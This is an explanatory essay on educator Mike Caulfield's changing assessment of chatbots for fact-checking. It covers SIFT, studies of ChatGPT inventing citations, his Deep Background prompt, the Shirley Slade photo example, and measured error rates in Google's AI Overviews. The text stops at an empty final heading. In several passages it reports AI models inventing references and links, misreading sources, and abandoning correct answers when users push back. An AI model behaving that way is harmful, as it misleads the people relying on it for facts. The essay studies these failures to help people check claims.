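# Mike Caulfield's changing assessment of chatbots for checking facts

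## What Caulfield said about ChatGPT before it could search the web

Mike Caulfield is a digital-literacy educator best known for SIFT, a short routine for checking claims on the internet. With Sam Wineburg, an emeritus professor of education at Stanford, he wrote *Verified* (2023), a guide to deciding what to believe online. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Caulfield thought it useless for checking facts, but by 2025 he was writing and promoting fact-checking prompts for chatbots that search the web as they answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns from a huge body of text to produce likely continuations of the text it receives.

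Caulfield began assessing chatbots after more than a decade of teaching people to search. He worked at Washington State University Vancouver, then at the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, and now manages academic technology at the university's Bothell campus. By his count, hundreds of universities use SIFT, and a search curriculum he developed with Google exists in a dozen languages.

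### SIFT and lateral reading

The four moves of SIFT are to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media to their original context. One case in *Verified* is a sugar-industry front group that presents itself as a scientific think tank. A reader who lands on such a group's website first stops. Caulfield told Jeffrey Young in *How to Help Students Avoid Getting Duped Online* (2023), an interview for the education site EdSurge, that the first thing to ask is whether you know what you are looking at. Many people instead take stopping to mean deciding whether the claim is true. To investigate the source, the reader leaves the site and searches for the group's name plus the word "wikipedia". Caulfield recalls in *SIFT for AI* that he tested this shortcut on hundreds of examples before he taught it. If the group is a lobbying operation, the reader looks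 elsewhere for better coverage of sugar and health. If the site cites a study that still seems to matter, the reader traces the claim back to the study.

Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about it. Wineburg and his colleague Sarah McGrew found that the professional fact-checkers they studied worked this way, and Caulfield built their finding into a 2017 textbook. He gave the moves their acronym in June 2019, according to *SIFT*, a history of the method on his project site.

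Caulfield meant SIFT to replace checklists such as the CRAAP test, which asks students to rate a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. A student with a checklist stays on the page and studies it, but most of the features found there, such as working links, clean prose, a professional homepage and badges, are easy to fake. Caulfield and Wineburg call these "gameable signals of credibility", a phrase highlighted in Oregon State University's 2023 review of *Verified*.

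Caulfield's project site lists some of SIFT's weak spots. Lateral reading can leave people more convinced of something false when they search in a "data void", a topic on which poor sources dominate the results. In a study of strategy training by Pimentel, Richey and colleagues (2025), seventh and eighth graders improved very little or grew suspicious of all news, true or false. So the method depends on decent pages being available and on readers being able to recognise them.

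### How a model without search cites a paper that does not exist

The first ChatGPT could not look anything up. Developers build this kind of model by repeatedly adjusting it on an enormous amount of text so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The result is a very large set of numbers that encode patterns in the text, not a store of documents. When a user asks a question, the model produces an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of the question and the answer so far. It usually gets something right if thousands of pages state it in the same way. If few pages mention it, the model still produces text that looks like a correct answer but may be wrong.

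Scholarly references follow a regular format of surname, year, title, journal, volume and pages. A model can fill in each part with something typical of the subject without consulting a library catalogue, so it can produce a correctly formatted reference to a paper that doesn't exist. Many researchers call this hallucination and also use the word for other factual errors, but Caulfield uses it only for output made up from nothing.

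Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, measured how often ChatGPT made up references. In the first week of April 2023, they had the free GPT-3.5 and the newer, paid GPT-4 each write a short literature review on each of 42 topics typical of American first-year assignments, from the purpose of Stonehenge to the effects of Brexit. The prompt asked for at least five scholarly sources. They then searched for all 636 cited works in Google Scholar, WorldCat, PubMed, publishers' sites and elsewhere. They were fairly lenient, counting a work as real if they could find one with roughly the right title and authors, and treating a wrong journal or year as an error in a real reference.

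| Walters and Wilder's results | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Works cited | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real references with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |

Only about a quarter of GPT-3.5's references were both real and correct, compared with roughly three in five of GPT-4's.

The invented references also looked plausible. Of the invented articles, 98% named a real journal. Every cited work was at least broadly relevant to the essay's topic. GPT-3.5 included web links with 18% of its invented references but only 5% of its real ones. A student could not have judged these essays by how their references looked. Asking ChatGPT would not have been a reliable check either, since several earlier studies had found that it often answered wrongly when users asked whether a citation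 was correct.

Walters and Wilder reasoned that pure prediction should get every reference wrong. To explain why some were real, they suggested that ChatGPT might partly recognise citations and copy them exactly. I don't think prediction would have to get them all wrong. When a passage appears often enough in the training data, the most likely continuation is the exact text, which is how such a model can recite a famous poem.

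Their figures fit that simpler account. Among the real references, GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34% of articles and chapters but the title wrong in only 6% of works. Other writers repeat titles more accurately than any other part of a reference.

The study tested the references that two models produced without search during one week of 2023. It did not test how well they checked claims. Still, Caulfield had spent years teaching students to trace claims to their sources, so a tool that made up sources was an obvious problem for him.

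### The October 2023 interview

Caulfield's remarks to Young, which EdSurge published on 10 October 2023, are good evidence of his early view because he made them at the time. He compared ChatGPT to the autocomplete on a phone. He said that when someone asks it for three reasons for the decline of the Roman Empire, it works out what people tend to say where they discuss that decline, talk about reasons and use the word "three". He said it does this "on multiple levels", so the answer can be compelling. He also granted that it could summarise well where it had plenty of text to draw on.

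Caulfield thought the model's biggest flaw was that it "doesn't really have communicative goals". Someone explaining the fall of Rome is trying to make a point and can notice when a sentence fails to make it. A model that continues text has no point to check the sentence against, so it can go wrong without any change in tone.

Caulfield concluded that people had the matter "upside down". They expected ChatGPT to help a novice perform like an expert, he said, when it was better suited to experts, who could quickly see whether a summary was helpful or wrong. He cited no data for this argument. If he was right, ChatGPT would be least safe for the people who needed it to check facts, because people mostly check claims on subjects they don't know well.

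The argument works better for some errors than for others. A historian will spot a bad account of Rome faster than a student will, but an invented reference to an obscure article could fool them both, and either could expose it with a quick search. SIFT is based on the idea that a novice can judge a source by looking elsewhere, and Caulfield's advice in the interview was consistent with that. He said ChatGPT let anyone produce text with a scholarly tone and footnotes, so those features were now "meaningless" as signs of quality, and readers had to leave the page and find out where the text came from. He was talking about people passing off machine-written text as their own knowledge, which is a wider worry than false references.

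He and Wineburg had already put a version of this into *Verified*. They had sent the publisher their final pages a week before ChatGPT came out, then begged for room to add a six-page postscript. In it, they wrote that building up context matters all the more "when the prose on the other side is crafted by a convincing machine", a line that Oregon State University's reviewer quotes. They advised readers to keep doing what the rest of the book taught. Caulfield still rates those six pages among the most accurate predictions of where things stood in 2025.

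### What he remembered in 2025

Looking back two years later, Caulfield was harsher. He told Stefanie Panke, in *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, that he "started as an AI skeptic". When he tried ChatGPT in November 2022, his reaction from a verification perspective was "This is junk." He said it got his standard tests "universally wrong" and its prose was homogenised.

In Teaching in Higher Ed's October 2025 podcast *Deep Background*, Caulfield called the early models "garbage" for anything verifiable. His example was a question people really do ask, which is where they should go to vote. Without search, a model's answer was a guess. It sometimes gave the polling place that had been right four years earlier, before the voter's ward changed, or the identification rules of another state. He preferred this example to the popular jokes about chatbots recommending glue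 on pizza because many of those came from people trying to make a system break.

Both voting errors are to be expected from text prediction. The model's training text ends at some date, so its answers can't reflect later changes. Pages about voter identification are also similar from state to state, so the model can easily produce a fluent answer that gives the wrong state's rule. A voter who believes these errors may go to the wrong polling place or arrive without the right ID.

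These are recollections, so they deserve a little caution. Caulfield did not tell Panke what his standard tests were or how many he ran, and he gave the podcast no dates or model names for the voting answers. By then he also had his own fact-checking prompt to explain, and a bleak starting point makes for a better story. Still, his 2023 interview with Young supports these recollections, although it was milder. He later remembered "junk", but he had told Young that ChatGPT could be good at summary.

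He also told Teaching in Higher Ed that by about 2023, or perhaps later, he had noticed that models "could simulate reasoning fairly well", though he did not think they reasoned. Teachers often use simulations, and a model that was unreliable on facts could still lay out the structure of an argument for students to analyze. He went on to write prompts that diagrammed arguments using a scheme from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, which separates a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption connecting the two. That interest also led to a custom version of ChatGPT, which he introduced in *How to use the Well-Grounded AI Argument Analyzer*.

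Using ChatGPT to diagram an argument avoids much of its trouble with facts. A student who supplies the argument can check the diagram against it and doesn't have to rely on ChatGPT for outside information, such as where to vote.

### "The SIFT of AI is SIFT"

By mid-2024, Caulfield's published view was mixed. Google had begun placing AI-written summaries above its search results, and in *Google Search's AI is (or should be) about cognitive load*, Caulfield tried one on whether better shoes help plantar fasciitis, a painful foot condition. He called the result "an answer from nowhere" because a reader could not tell whether it drew on the Mayo Clinic or on a shoe company. It also left out the advice to wear shoes indoors, which he kept finding when he did the search himself. He still thought the summary might serve as one step in a search, since it gave an untrained user the useful terms and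 a rough sense of the consensus. But he worried that people might stop there because "it looks like an answer".

A librarian who read the post shared Caulfield's complaint about blended sources but was less hopeful about the rest. The librarian argued in Necessary Nuance's *We Need to Talk About Google. Again* that the benefit of a summary comes from the work of summarising, which the user now skips. Caulfield had conceded much the same point when he wrote about indoor shoes.

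In public, Caulfield kept his old position. Audiences had been asking him since 2022 what "SIFT for AI" would look like, and he found the question meaningless. "The SIFT of AI is SIFT!" he would answer. "You don't have to change!" His argument was sound for machine-written articles that someone posts, because a reader can still ask who posted them, look for better coverage and trace their claims. SIFT fits less well when the reader is talking to the chatbot directly. An answer from a model without search has no author to investigate and no link to trace, so the reader can only look for better coverage elsewhere. His advice therefore offered little to people who were going to use chatbots anyway.

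Caulfield's position changed in October 2024, after he gave the keynote at an information literacy conference at Plymouth State. By his own account, the talk was poor. The microphone kept cutting out and he was jet-lagged, but the bigger problem was that he came to talk about SIFT and search while everyone else wanted to hear about AI. He began to wonder whether he would spend the next few decades repeating his old material, when librarians could teach SIFT perfectly well without him.

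On the flight home he decided to stop "dabbling with AI on the margins" and work seriously on what it meant for critical thinking and checking sources. If chatbots turned out to be hopeless, he would go on the lecture circuit and explain why; if they turned out to be wonderful, society would benefit and he would look for somewhere else to be useful. He thought a flawed tool that he had some idea how to improve might bring back his enthusiasm, and he wrote a year or so later that this was what he found.

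## Deep Background: a fact-checking prompt for models that search

Caulfield's new enthusiasm depended on chatbots' access to search engines, which ChatGPT lacked in 2022 and developers had since begun to add. He told Teaching in Higher Ed that most people never really master search, and he wondered what would happen if a model simulated reasoning about search results. He said it did "pretty good on factual matters". He thought it worked through a set of results better than the average person, though not as well as a master fact-checker.

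### What search changes

A search-enabled model still works by predicting text, but it bases its predictions partly on search results. When a user enters a claim, the model writes one or more search queries. Software sends them to a search engine and adds material from the results to the conversation, and the model continues from there. If someone asks where to vote and the results include the county election office's page, the model is now most likely to give the address on that page rather than an old one from its training text. The model compares the retrieved sources, summarises them and attaches links. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

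Caulfield told Panke that with search, chatbots are "no longer just text-prediction engines". That fairly describes what they can do, but they still generate the summary by predicting text, and can generate the links that way too. A model can misread a good page, rely on a poor one or produce a web address that doesn't exist. Even so, users are better off than before, because they can open the links and check them.

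Caulfield called the combination "scaffolded search". In education, scaffolding is temporary support with the parts of a task that a learner can't yet do. Here the user is still searching, and the model goes through the results and summarises them. It also helps at the start. Many people who want to check a claim freeze in front of the search box, a problem Caulfield calls "keyword paralysis", but with a chatbot they can paste in the whole claim.

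In September 2025 Caulfield put the idea more briefly in the title of a post, *It's a Fancy Search Result*, and called it a simplification in the subtitle. The phrase fits his advice to the podcast's listeners not to argue with a chatbot. If it changes its answer, that may only be because they pressed it to agree, and if it doesn't, they are no better off. People don't argue with a page of search results but read it and decide whether to search again.

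### The instructions Caulfield wrote

Caulfield turned the idea into a prompt, a set of instructions for a model. He gave it away in the first half of 2025, in *SIFT Toolbox for Claude Released*, after working on it for about six months on evenings and weekends. It was roughly 12,000 characters long. A user pasted it into Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which then cost $20 a month, and entered a claim or a screenshot. Caulfield later renamed the prompt Deep Background.

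The prompt requires a reply in seven parts, always in the same order:

1. a table of verified facts;
2. a table of errors and corrections;
3. a short list of the main corrections;
4. a table rating each source;
5. a corrected summary of two or three paragraphs, with links;
6. a verdict;
7. a research tip.

Caulfield said he wanted to force the model to "show its work". Putting the verdict sixth, after the tables of evidence, probably helps as well. A model writes from beginning to end, so the verdict can draw on what is already in the tables. If the verdict came first, the tables might merely justify it.

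He also had the model sort evidence into six types: documentation, personal testimony, statistics, analysis, reporting and common knowledge. Each type comes with its own question for the model to ask, such as whether a photograph is real and unaltered, whether a witness was there, or whether an expert has relevant expertise and a record of being careful with the truth. State-controlled media get an asterisk and a warning not to rely on them where the state's interests are involved.

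The model then scores evidence from 1 to 5. Original documents get a 5, news reports from the time a 4, later memoirs a 2 or 3, and social media posts a 1 or 2, though Caulfield wanted the model to use such posts to show how people were talking about a subject. This scale suits history better than science because it gives scholarly research a 3 or 4, below any official record, although a separate list in the same prompt gives academic sources a 4 or 5. The scores can look like measurements, but they are the model's own judgments and nobody has calibrated them.

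Caulfield used Toulmin's scheme again to analyze the argument itself. For example, someone might claim that playing chess improves children's performance in other school subjects, and offer as evidence that chess players get better marks. The unstated assumption, which Toulmin called the warrant, is that chess caused the better marks by training thinking that carries over to algebra or reading. One possible rebuttal is that stronger pupils are more likely to join a chess club. Stating the warrant makes it clearer that the search should be for studies that gave some children chess lessons and compared them with similar children who did something else. The prompt takes the model through the claim, its assumptions, the evidence, possible rebuttals and counter-evidence before it reaches a verdict.

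The last important part of the prompt is the command "another round", which the user can type after the first reply to make the model search again. Following the prompt's procedure for comparing sources, the model looks for one source that conflicts with the majority view, one that supports it and one that gives a completely different answer. This guards against a first search that happens to return only pages that agree.

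Caulfield said on the podcast that the command worked as he had planned but that his reaction surprised him. He felt relief when he read in the model's response that a second round had "revealed some concerning information", and he found the result easier to take in than a perfect answer on the first try. He concluded that people process research as a journey. That may be a good reason to teach with the command, but a feeling of discovery isn't evidence that the second answer is better. A model told to find a dissenting source will often find one, even when experts have settled the question.

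### Does chess help with other subjects?

Caulfield announced a free version of the tool in June 2025 in *Deep Background GPT Released*. A GPT here is a customised version of ChatGPT that anyone with an account can open. *Education Week* had just run a story saying that chess could boost performance in other academic subjects, and Caulfield used this claim to demonstrate the tool. He selected o3, an OpenAI model, and typed in the claim. The reply listed relevant facts with clarifications and links, then possible errors alongside the sources that seemed to conflict with them, then a summary of the corrections. He typed "another round" to "fact-check the fact-check", and finally "context report" for a short account of what mattered.

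Caulfield told Panke that he had expected a "fully garbage claim", because far transfer, in which practice at one skill improves a very different one, is extremely rare. Deep Background also found that research did not support the narrow claim. But under the heading "Potential leads" it listed promising effects on children's self-worth and their belief in their own abilities. Caulfield decided he had been looking at the question too narrowly.

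The example is a weak test of accuracy, since he knew roughly what the answer should be and the tool agreed with him. It is better evidence that he values the tool for contextualization, meaning an account of where a claim comes from, what others know about it and what it is evidence for. He later removed the section giving a fact-checker's likely verdict because people "get locked onto that". The section for leads is risky too, because a model will tend to fill it whether or not the claim deserves any.

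### How Caulfield tested it

By the first release, Caulfield had run nearly 1,000 prompts through the tool and checked every line of the output for about 150 of them. He had tested the final summary on more than 500 items and said it beat the alternatives "in both accuracy and provenance". He later told Panke that he had run thousands of questions and claims. As an example of proper testing, he described taking 50 responses and opening all 20 links in each. Few people who publish prompts test them this thoroughly, and he complained that hardly anyone talks about it.

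Still, these numbers are of limited use to readers. Caulfield did not publish the claims, the outputs or a count of the errors he found, and he did not name the alternatives. Even if the 150 outputs he checked had been a fair sample and none had contained invented material, the true rate of outputs with invented material could have been as high as about 2%.

Caulfield also reported no control test in which the same model checked the same claims with search but without his instructions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from his 12,000-character prompt and how much came from search. He wrote the prompt, chose the tests and marked the answers himself. An independent marker who didn't know which answers came from Deep Background might have scored them differently.

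His largest public demonstration was a check of the MAHA report, the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. In *Annotating the "MAHA report" with AI* (8 June 2025), Caulfield attached linked context reports to more than 50 claims, all from the introduction (pages 7 to 19), which is dense with statistics. The introduction states, for instance, that childhood cancer has risen by more than 40% since 1975 and that more than one in five children over six are obese. He wanted to see what happens when a tool lets someone check nearly everything in a document, including the parts that turn out to be right.

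Each claim took about 20 minutes with Caulfield guiding the model, so 50 claims would take about 17 hours, which he called "a very long weekend". This was closer to research than to the SIFT routine he teaches, which takes 30 to 60 seconds. He had checked the output "only in the briefest way", generally for less than 15 minutes a claim, and he told readers to treat it as a first pass and check all facts where mistakes would have serious consequences. The project shows that one person can now annotate a dozen pages of a government report in their spare time, but it includes no figure for how often the annotations were right.

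### The same prompt on different models

Results depended heavily on the model. Caulfield made these observations in 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of the ones he tried.

| Model | What Caulfield reported with his prompt |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 | His preferred models, on a paid account so that they would run enough searches |
| OpenAI o3 | Ran "fairly well", with nothing made up in his tests |
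| ChatGPT 4.5 | Often strayed from the format and invented links |
| GPT-4o | "An absolute mess" |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | Invented links from about the tenth or eleventh onwards |

The Gemini result is the most instructive because it shows that a user who checks only the top of a list can trust the rest too much. Caulfield said he would have recommended the model if he had opened only the first few links. He didn't explain why the problems started so late in the list. The model may have used up the pages it had found and gone on producing addresses that looked like the earlier ones, much as GPT-3.5 had produced references.

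The failures also show the limits of instructions. Caulfield ended the prompt with a checklist that told the model to make sure every link led directly to an existing page, but ChatGPT 4.5 often invented links anyway.

For the free version, Caulfield cut the prompt from about 3,300 words to 1,100 to fit ChatGPT's length limit, and removed all the instructions for analysing images. He warned users in capital letters that using any model other than o3 would take the error rate "from something very low to something substantial", but gave no figures.

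He also had to soften his main claim about the tool. He originally called it "a non-hallucinating rigorous AI-based fact-checker", as beSpacific's repost of the announcement shows. He then changed this to "(largely) non-hallucinating" and added a footnote explaining that he was using "hallucinating" in his narrow sense, so the tool could still confuse or misinterpret things. He added that he could vouch only for his own tests on o3, and that those did not guarantee future results.

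The footnote is a significant concession. Caulfield told Panke that most of what people call misinformation consists of true facts presented as evidence for things they don't support. A tool that never invents anything can make the same mistake by citing a real study for a conclusion the study doesn't reach. To catch this, someone has to read the page as well as check that the link works.

### An independent test on political claims

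No independent group has published a test of Deep Background, but researchers have measured what search adds. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They told each model a claim and who made it, and asked for the rating that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, had assigned. The models could choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they lacked enough information. The main comparison used 6,137 claims from an archive covering 2007 to October 2024.

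The researchers scored the models using macro F1. For each rating, precision is how often PolitiFact agreed when the model gave that rating, and recall is how often the model agreed when PolitiFact gave it. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the average F1 across all six ratings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. The test is strict because a model gets no credit for answering "False" when PolitiFact chose "Pants on Fire".

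Standard models without search scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, did little better. Where they improved at all, the average gain was 0.06. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Stanford's announcement, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, puts the best setup's score without help at 0.27. That setup used GPT-4o, so search raised its score to roughly 0.77. DeVerna and colleagues call the gains from search "only moderate", which understates this result.

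Their caution makes more sense for Google's models, which scored worse with search than without it. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a link in just 14 of its answers, and the reasoning version included none. GPT-4o with search gave at least one link in 64% of its answers, and in 46% it linked to the PolitiFact article that had rated the claim.

The researchers then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles as evidence. For each claim, software picked the most similar summaries from a database of about 24,000, and 98% of the time the right one was among the top six. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. The researchers concluded that the main limit is whether models have the right information, rather than how they reason about it. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so a model could do very well by finding the matching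 summary and copying the rating.

The study supports half of Caulfield's explanation, since search made a far larger difference than reasoning from training alone, at least for OpenAI's models. It offers less evidence on his idea of simulating reasoning over search results. The only model that combined search with a special reasoning mode was the Gemini version that supplied no links, and the researchers didn't test Claude or give o3 a search tool. GPT-4o's good score doesn't contradict Caulfield's complaint about the model, because choosing one of six labels is much easier than writing a seven-part report full of tables and links.

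The result may not extend to all claims. For nearly half of its answers, GPT-4o had found the published fact-check. That is good practice, and SIFT teaches people to do the same when they look for better coverage. But many claims have no published fact-check, and DeVerna and colleagues warn that models may do worse on breaking news.

### Good at coverage, weak at tracing

Caulfield described a similar limit when Teaching in Higher Ed asked which parts of SIFT had been hardest to get a model to do. He rated models "excellent" at finding better coverage and said that, with the right prompt, they could find a wider and more relevant set of sources than he might find himself. He said they struggled most with tracing. For example, he could trace a historical photograph to an archive such as Getty's, and learn who took it, when and where, much faster than a model could.

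Finding coverage of a claim and finding the original record of a photograph call for different kinds of search. A model checking whether chess raises test scores can use any of a dozen good articles, which probably contain the words in the claim. A photograph may have only one original archive record, and to find it a model has to match the image or guess the words in the archivist's caption. Caulfield said that models were "not great at visual recognition" and still sent out "a wide net" when the task called for one particular item. He also thought that AI systems treated provenance, the record of where something came from, as "a bolt on afterthought".

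He had tried to correct for this in the full prompt, where he tells the model to search Alamy, Getty, the Library of Congress and Granger whenever a user uploads a photograph, to link to any match and to encourage the user to compare the two pictures by eye. In October 2025, months after writing those instructions, he still said tracing was the one part of SIFT where models were not "up to par".

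## The Shirley Slade photograph: wrong first answers and follow-up questions

Caulfield's clearest example of what to do when a search-enabled model gets something wrong involves a photograph that people often share online, wrongly believing it shows Shirley Slade. Slade flew for the Women Airforce Service Pilots during the Second World War and appeared on the cover of *Life* in 1943. In a post of 7 September 2025, Caulfield wrote that AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works like a chatbot, usually caught the mistake but occasionally accepted the false caption.

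In *Is the LLM response wrong*, a note named after Caulfield's post, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this "the curse of non-deterministic systems". A model normally picks each piece of text partly at random from the likely options, so the same question can lead to different search queries, pages and answers. If the pages it retrieves repeat the caption, its answer probably will too.

To correct this, Caulfield asked for the evidence "for and against this being a real photo of Shirley Slade". The reply began with a statement that there was compelling evidence both ways and ended with a firm conclusion that the photo was a fake. Willison compared this to telling a model to "think step by step", which often improves answers because the model writes out its working before concluding.

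Caulfield gave Teaching in Higher Ed a second example, about a man who had supposedly lived long enough to meet both Washington and Lincoln, and had voted for Washington. The model's first reply endorsed the story. When asked for the evidence for and against it, the model answered that the man could not have voted for Washington because he lived in Connecticut, which held no popular vote in 1789. (Its legislature chose the electors.) A search for the man's name might never turn up this fact, because it is about the election. It disproves only the vote, and he could still have met Washington.

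Both examples are persuasive, but they are weak tests of whether follow-up questions help. AI Mode usually got the Slade picture right, so someone who received the wrong answer could probably have got the right one by asking the same question again in a new window. To show that the follow-up itself helps, a researcher would have to collect many wrong answers and compare follow-ups with fresh attempts. They would also need to include genuine photographs, because a question that merely made the model more likely to call any photograph fake would still do well on fakes.

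### Inventing, misreading and repeating

Caulfield complained in the same post that people used "hallucination" for any error or imperfect summary, which had made the term "nearly worthless". AI Mode's wrong answers about Slade correctly summarised pages that were wrong, so they were not hallucinations in his narrow sense.

Different errors need different checks. The middle example below comes from The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article about the summaries Google places above its search results.

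| Error | Example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing something | A reference to a paper that doesn't exist | Searching for the paper |
| Misreading a source | Google's summary reported no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, yet linked to the website that lists him | Reading the linked page |
| Accurately repeating a false source | AI Mode's wrong answers about Slade | Looking for other sources |

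Someone who calls all three kinds of error hallucination will tend to conclude that the model makes things up and that the only option is to distrust it. Caulfield argues that the obvious response to the third kind is to keep looking. He described many such answers as the result of "an investigation aborted too soon". He also said they were "not errors at all", which goes too far, because a person who reads that the picture shows Slade has still received a wrong answer, even if the model summarised its sources faithfully.

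He had argued against blurring these differences in June 2025, in *Why the "Everything is Hallucination" Argument Makes Me Roll My Eyes*, a post on his newsletter, *The End(s) of Argument*. The argument he rejects is that all of a model's output is hallucination because the same process produces its true and false statements. The same process does produce both, but calling all the output hallucination doesn't help anyone find the false statements. Caulfield's subtitle mentions the Gulf of Tonkin, where in August 1964 American sailors reported an attack that had not happened, partly because they misread their radar. An invented report would have been just as false, but better radar training would not have prevented it.

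Other writers use "hallucination" in ways that support his complaint. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, applies it to a Google summary that cited an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers. Caulfield would say the summary accurately repeated a false source. Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, counts a claim as hallucinated if the model's source material doesn't support it. By that definition, even a true statement can be a hallucination. AI Mode's mistake about Slade isn't one, because its source pages carried the false caption.

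Caulfield's categories are more useful for choosing a remedy, but the user can't tell at first which kind of error they have, because a made-up fact, a misread page and a repeated falsehood look the same in a fluent answer. The user has to open a link or two to find out.

### Asking for evidence instead of arguing

Caulfield calls his neutral follow-ups "sorting prompts". Besides the request for evidence for and against a claim, he suggested "Facts and misconceptions and hype about what I posted". He also suggested telling the chatbot to look at the most recent information, link to it, and summarise how it changes the analysis, if at all.

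He prefers these follow-up questions to arguing, since a model that is pressed either agrees with the user or repeats its answer. Both responses have a plausible explanation. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly, so an apology is a likely continuation of "you're wrong". But the model is also continuing from its earlier answer, which makes repeating that answer likely too. An objection without evidence gives the model no new information to use. A request for evidence on both sides can prompt new searches, and the model then writes its conclusion after text that includes the case against its first answer.

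The wording of the first question matters for a similar reason. On 30 August 2025 Caulfield had written about confirmation bias in chatbots' responses and how teachers might deal with it. Confirmation bias is people's habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what they already believe. A chatbot can reinforce this habit because it builds its searches from the user's words. If a parent asks why chess improves children's marks, both the queries and the pages they return will probably be about chess improving marks. Including "for and against" in the question puts both sides into the search.

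Some of his prompts are more neutral than others. Asking for misconceptions and hype assumes that there are some, and a model will tend to supply them even for a claim that is simply true. The for-and-against question has a milder form of this problem, because it can make a settled matter look like a debate. The Slade reply began that way, with "compelling" evidence on both sides, before it reached the right conclusion.

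Many people would first follow up by asking "Are you sure?" Caulfield tested that question on 9 September 2025 in what he called "a very minimal test", and reported "fairly clear results" and the verdict "yes, it's bad".

Larger tests give him partial support. Digital Journal reported in 2026 on a test by TELUS Digital, a technology-services company, of four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions with one correct answer each. After each answer, the researchers challenged the model with prompts such as "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong". The effect depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more likely to change its answers, sometimes from correct to incorrect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 often kept its first answer. Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers and fixed some of its mistakes. Two years earlier, *Understanding the Effects of Iterative Prompting on Truthfulness* had reported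 a marked fall in accuracy and a pattern of apologetic replies when researchers simply prompted models to reconsider.

These experiments are better evidence of what to avoid than of what to do. Checking a claim on the web differs from solving a maths problem because a second search can find facts that the first one missed. Caulfield's own evidence for sorting prompts is his experience. In a passage quoted in the blog post *sorting prompt*, he wrote that a second pass nearly always improves the result if the user avoids "putting a thumb on the scale". The blogger set up a keyboard shortcut for the for-and-against question and soon saw "much better results", but didn't measure them either.

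### How often first answers are wrong

The value of a follow-up question depends partly on how often the first answer needs one. In 2026, two groups measured this for Google's AI Overviews, a different product from the one Caulfield used. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* explains that an Overview appears automatically above ordinary search results, while AI Mode is a separate option where people can ask follow-up questions.

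Oumi did its analysis at the request of The New York Times. It ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and repeated them in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model behind the Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi used GPT-5 to check whether each Overview gave the right answer, and a model of its own to check whether the cited sources supported each sentence.

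Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers that the cited sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. By Oumi's count, only 39% of the later Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes". Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that Google's preferred alternative is a corrected set with about a quarter of SimpleQA's questions, and that Gemini models' scores on the two sets are within about three percentage points of each other. This answers the first objection well, but not the second. People mostly ask Google easier questions than those in SimpleQA, so the error rate for everyday searches may be lower.

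The Times article nevertheless applied Oumi's error rate to all of Google's five trillion searches a year and arrived at tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. This assumes that every search produces an Overview. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) entered 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 for *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, and only 13.7% produced one. At that rate, the total would still be about seven million wrong answers an hour.

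Xu and colleagues, at Washington University in St. Louis, also scored the quality of the sources from 0 to 1, using expert and public ratings of news sites. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. Social media and similar sites made up 14% of the Overviews' links and 41% of the ordinary ones. This gives some support to Caulfield's view that these systems are good at finding coverage.

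The researchers then used another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked.

| Xu and colleagues' verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
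| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows total 11.0%, but the true figure may be lower. The researchers did not collect text from social media or video sites, and if those pages supported every claim they might have, the total would drop to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. The correlation between the quality of the sources and whether the claims matched them was close to zero.

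Oumi's equivalent figure is much worse, with a third of claims unsupported. Different methods probably explain part of the gap. Xu and colleagues searched the whole of each cited page, while Oumi mainly used the passage that Google's link highlighted, so it could count a claim as unsupported when the evidence was elsewhere on the page. Oumi's questions were also harder, and it had a commercial reason to publicise its fact-checking model.

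An Overview that repeated the false caption under Slade's picture and linked to a page with that caption would have earned Xu and colleagues' best rating, which measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. Only Oumi's accuracy test, which compared answers with known facts, could have caught the error. Neither group asked a follow-up question, so their work shows how much room there is for sorting prompts to help, but not whether they do.

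### Whether the user needs to know the answer already

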